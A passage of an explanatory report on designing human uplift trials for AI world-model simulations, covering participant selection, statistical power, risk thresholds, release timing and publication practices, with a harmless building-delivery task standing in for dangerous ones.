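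People who rarely use AI may get less out of a generative simulation than they would after a few months of regular use. Evaluators should measure participants' experience with AI beforehand, spread experienced users evenly across the groups and train everyone. The training should include practice with the simulation's controls in a building unrelated to the test. Otherwise the trial may partly measure how quickly people learn the software.

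### Novices or experts?

Researchers disagree about whose uplift matters most. Some favor testing novices because there are far more of them than experts, so even a small improvement could produce many more capable people. Large groups of novices with similar skills are also easier to recruit, while experts differ widely and their time is expensive.

The argument for testing experts is that they will probably benefit from a new system first, because they know what to ask for and can recognise a bad answer. By the time complete novices succeed, people with partial expertise may have been getting useful help for months or years. Developers who wait for a trial to show uplift in novices could react too late. In a post of personal reflections on METR's website, one of the laboratory trial's organisers says researchers should start piloting trials with experts now, but acknowledges that these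 will be much harder to run.

Simulations make this disagreement harder to settle, because experts may notice false details that would mislead a beginner, but may also have less to learn. The most informative participants could be people who know the basics but lack experience of the task. For the delivery trial, these might be people who have worked in a warehouse but never coordinated emergency supplies.

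Testing each expert both with and without AI would avoid having to find two groups with equal skills. This can work for a chatbot, which evaluators can take away, but it works less well for a simulation, because people keep what they have learned from it. Using a different building for each test would help, but people could still use any general method of finding rooms that they had learned from the first simulation.

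A trial could include both novices and experts, but it would need many more people to show that one benefits more than the other. *Principles and Guidelines* estimates that testing for such a difference takes about four times as many participants as testing for an overall effect. A trial with 185 people in each of two groups would have to grow from 370 people to about 1,480. It would probably be more practical to run separate trials and compare the estimates cautiously.

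Evaluators can't recruit attackers, and volunteers differ from attackers in motivation and in what they have to lose. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend describing the imagined attacker's skills and resources before choosing participants. A trial of students paid by the hour could then support a claim about inexperienced people working alone, but not about a well-funded organisation.

### From a result to a decision

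A developer's risk threshold is a level of capability or uplift at which it promises to add safeguards. To use a trial for this purpose, the developer should decide beforehand which results would trigger which actions. Suppose it decides that a rise of ten percentage points on the delivery task would justify restricting access to the simulation. The result could then fall into one of three categories:

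- **Above the threshold:** the whole 95 per cent interval for the effect is above ten points, so the developer restricts access.
- **Below the threshold:** the whole interval is below ten points, so the trial gives no reason for restrictions on this task.
- **Unclear:** the interval includes ten points, so the developer needs more evidence or a temporary precaution.

If 55 per cent succeeded with ordinary resources and 60 per cent with the simulation, in groups of 185, the confidence interval for the uplift would run from about −5 to 15 points. The difference would not be significant, but a ten-point uplift would still be possible. If the simulation had no effect, the developer would need about 390 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of ruling out a ten-point uplift. Showing that a simulation is safe enough can therefore take more people than detecting a fairly large effect.

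The threshold is a judgement, because the effect of a ten-point rise in delivering boxes on the number of attacks depends on who has access, how many of them would attempt one and whether the task includes the hardest part of an operation. Evaluators could ask experts in advance what different results would imply, as the Forecasting Research Institute did for the laboratory trial, which would make an unwelcome result harder to explain away.

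Trials also take longer than developers usually allow before a release. According to the organiser's post on METR's website, setting up the laboratory trial took four people more than a year, and four new leading models came out while it was running. The organiser personally suggests running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that developers can repeat for every model. A large trial of simulations, for example, might show that misplaced doors mislead people but wrong colours don't. Developers could then count the misplaced doors in each new model's simulations without recruiting participants.

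Under this schedule, a developer might release a model before the next trial shows that it is dangerous. The organiser accepts this risk if the developer can tighten the safeguards later, misuse in the meantime is unlikely, and the harm would be tolerable. The schedule doesn't work for models that people can download, because the developer can't take them back. The organiser also advises developers to build safeguards before a trial shows they are necessary, because effective ones can take months to develop.

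### Do safety frameworks cover world models?

It is unclear whether a world model would have to pass an uplift test under current safety frameworks. Google (2026) describes its Frontier Safety Framework as a way to manage emerging risks from "frontier AI models". That phrase could include Genie 4, or only general-purpose models such as Gemini.

Google DeepMind's *Imagen 4 Model Card* offers a rough comparison. It describes testing an image generator for violent, hateful and sexual content, with extra attention to child safety. Such tests are useful, but they check what a picture shows, not what someone can learn from it. A content filter would not block a simulated corridor, even if walking through it helped someone find their way around the real building.

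*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, notes that there seems to be more agreement on thresholds for chemical and biological misuse than in many other areas. A simulation that helped people plan a conventional attack might therefore not reach any existing threshold. Developers could address this by defining a threshold based on how much an AI system improves people's performance, whatever type of system it is.

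### What to publish

Evaluators can publish more about a trial that uses harmless tasks than about one that uses dangerous materials. For the delivery task, they could safely publish the design, the number of participants, the success rates and the size of the effect. Publishing an analysis of which harmful activities use the same skills, or of which practice methods worked best, would be riskier because it could give attackers useful advice.

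An advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts considered the risks of publishing Hong and colleagues' results and authorised publication. Two of the trial's funders each had a representative on the board. For a trial of a company's own simulation, a board without anyone from that company would be more convincing, since the company could benefit from keeping a bad result secret.

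Secrecy already makes uplift studies hard to judge. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed, three were not expected to be published, for commercial or security reasons. One practitioner said that developers often don't report whether participants had a day or a week for a task. Such details rarely help an attacker, but readers need them to interpret the result.

McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave hazardous details out of public reports, give them to an independent third party such as a government AI security institute, and publish a statement from that party. Their standard is for tests of AI models without human users, but the same arrangement would suit trials with people. If the third party also received the evaluators' plan before the trial began, it could confirm that the evaluators reported the outcome they originally chose and left out only hazardous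 details.
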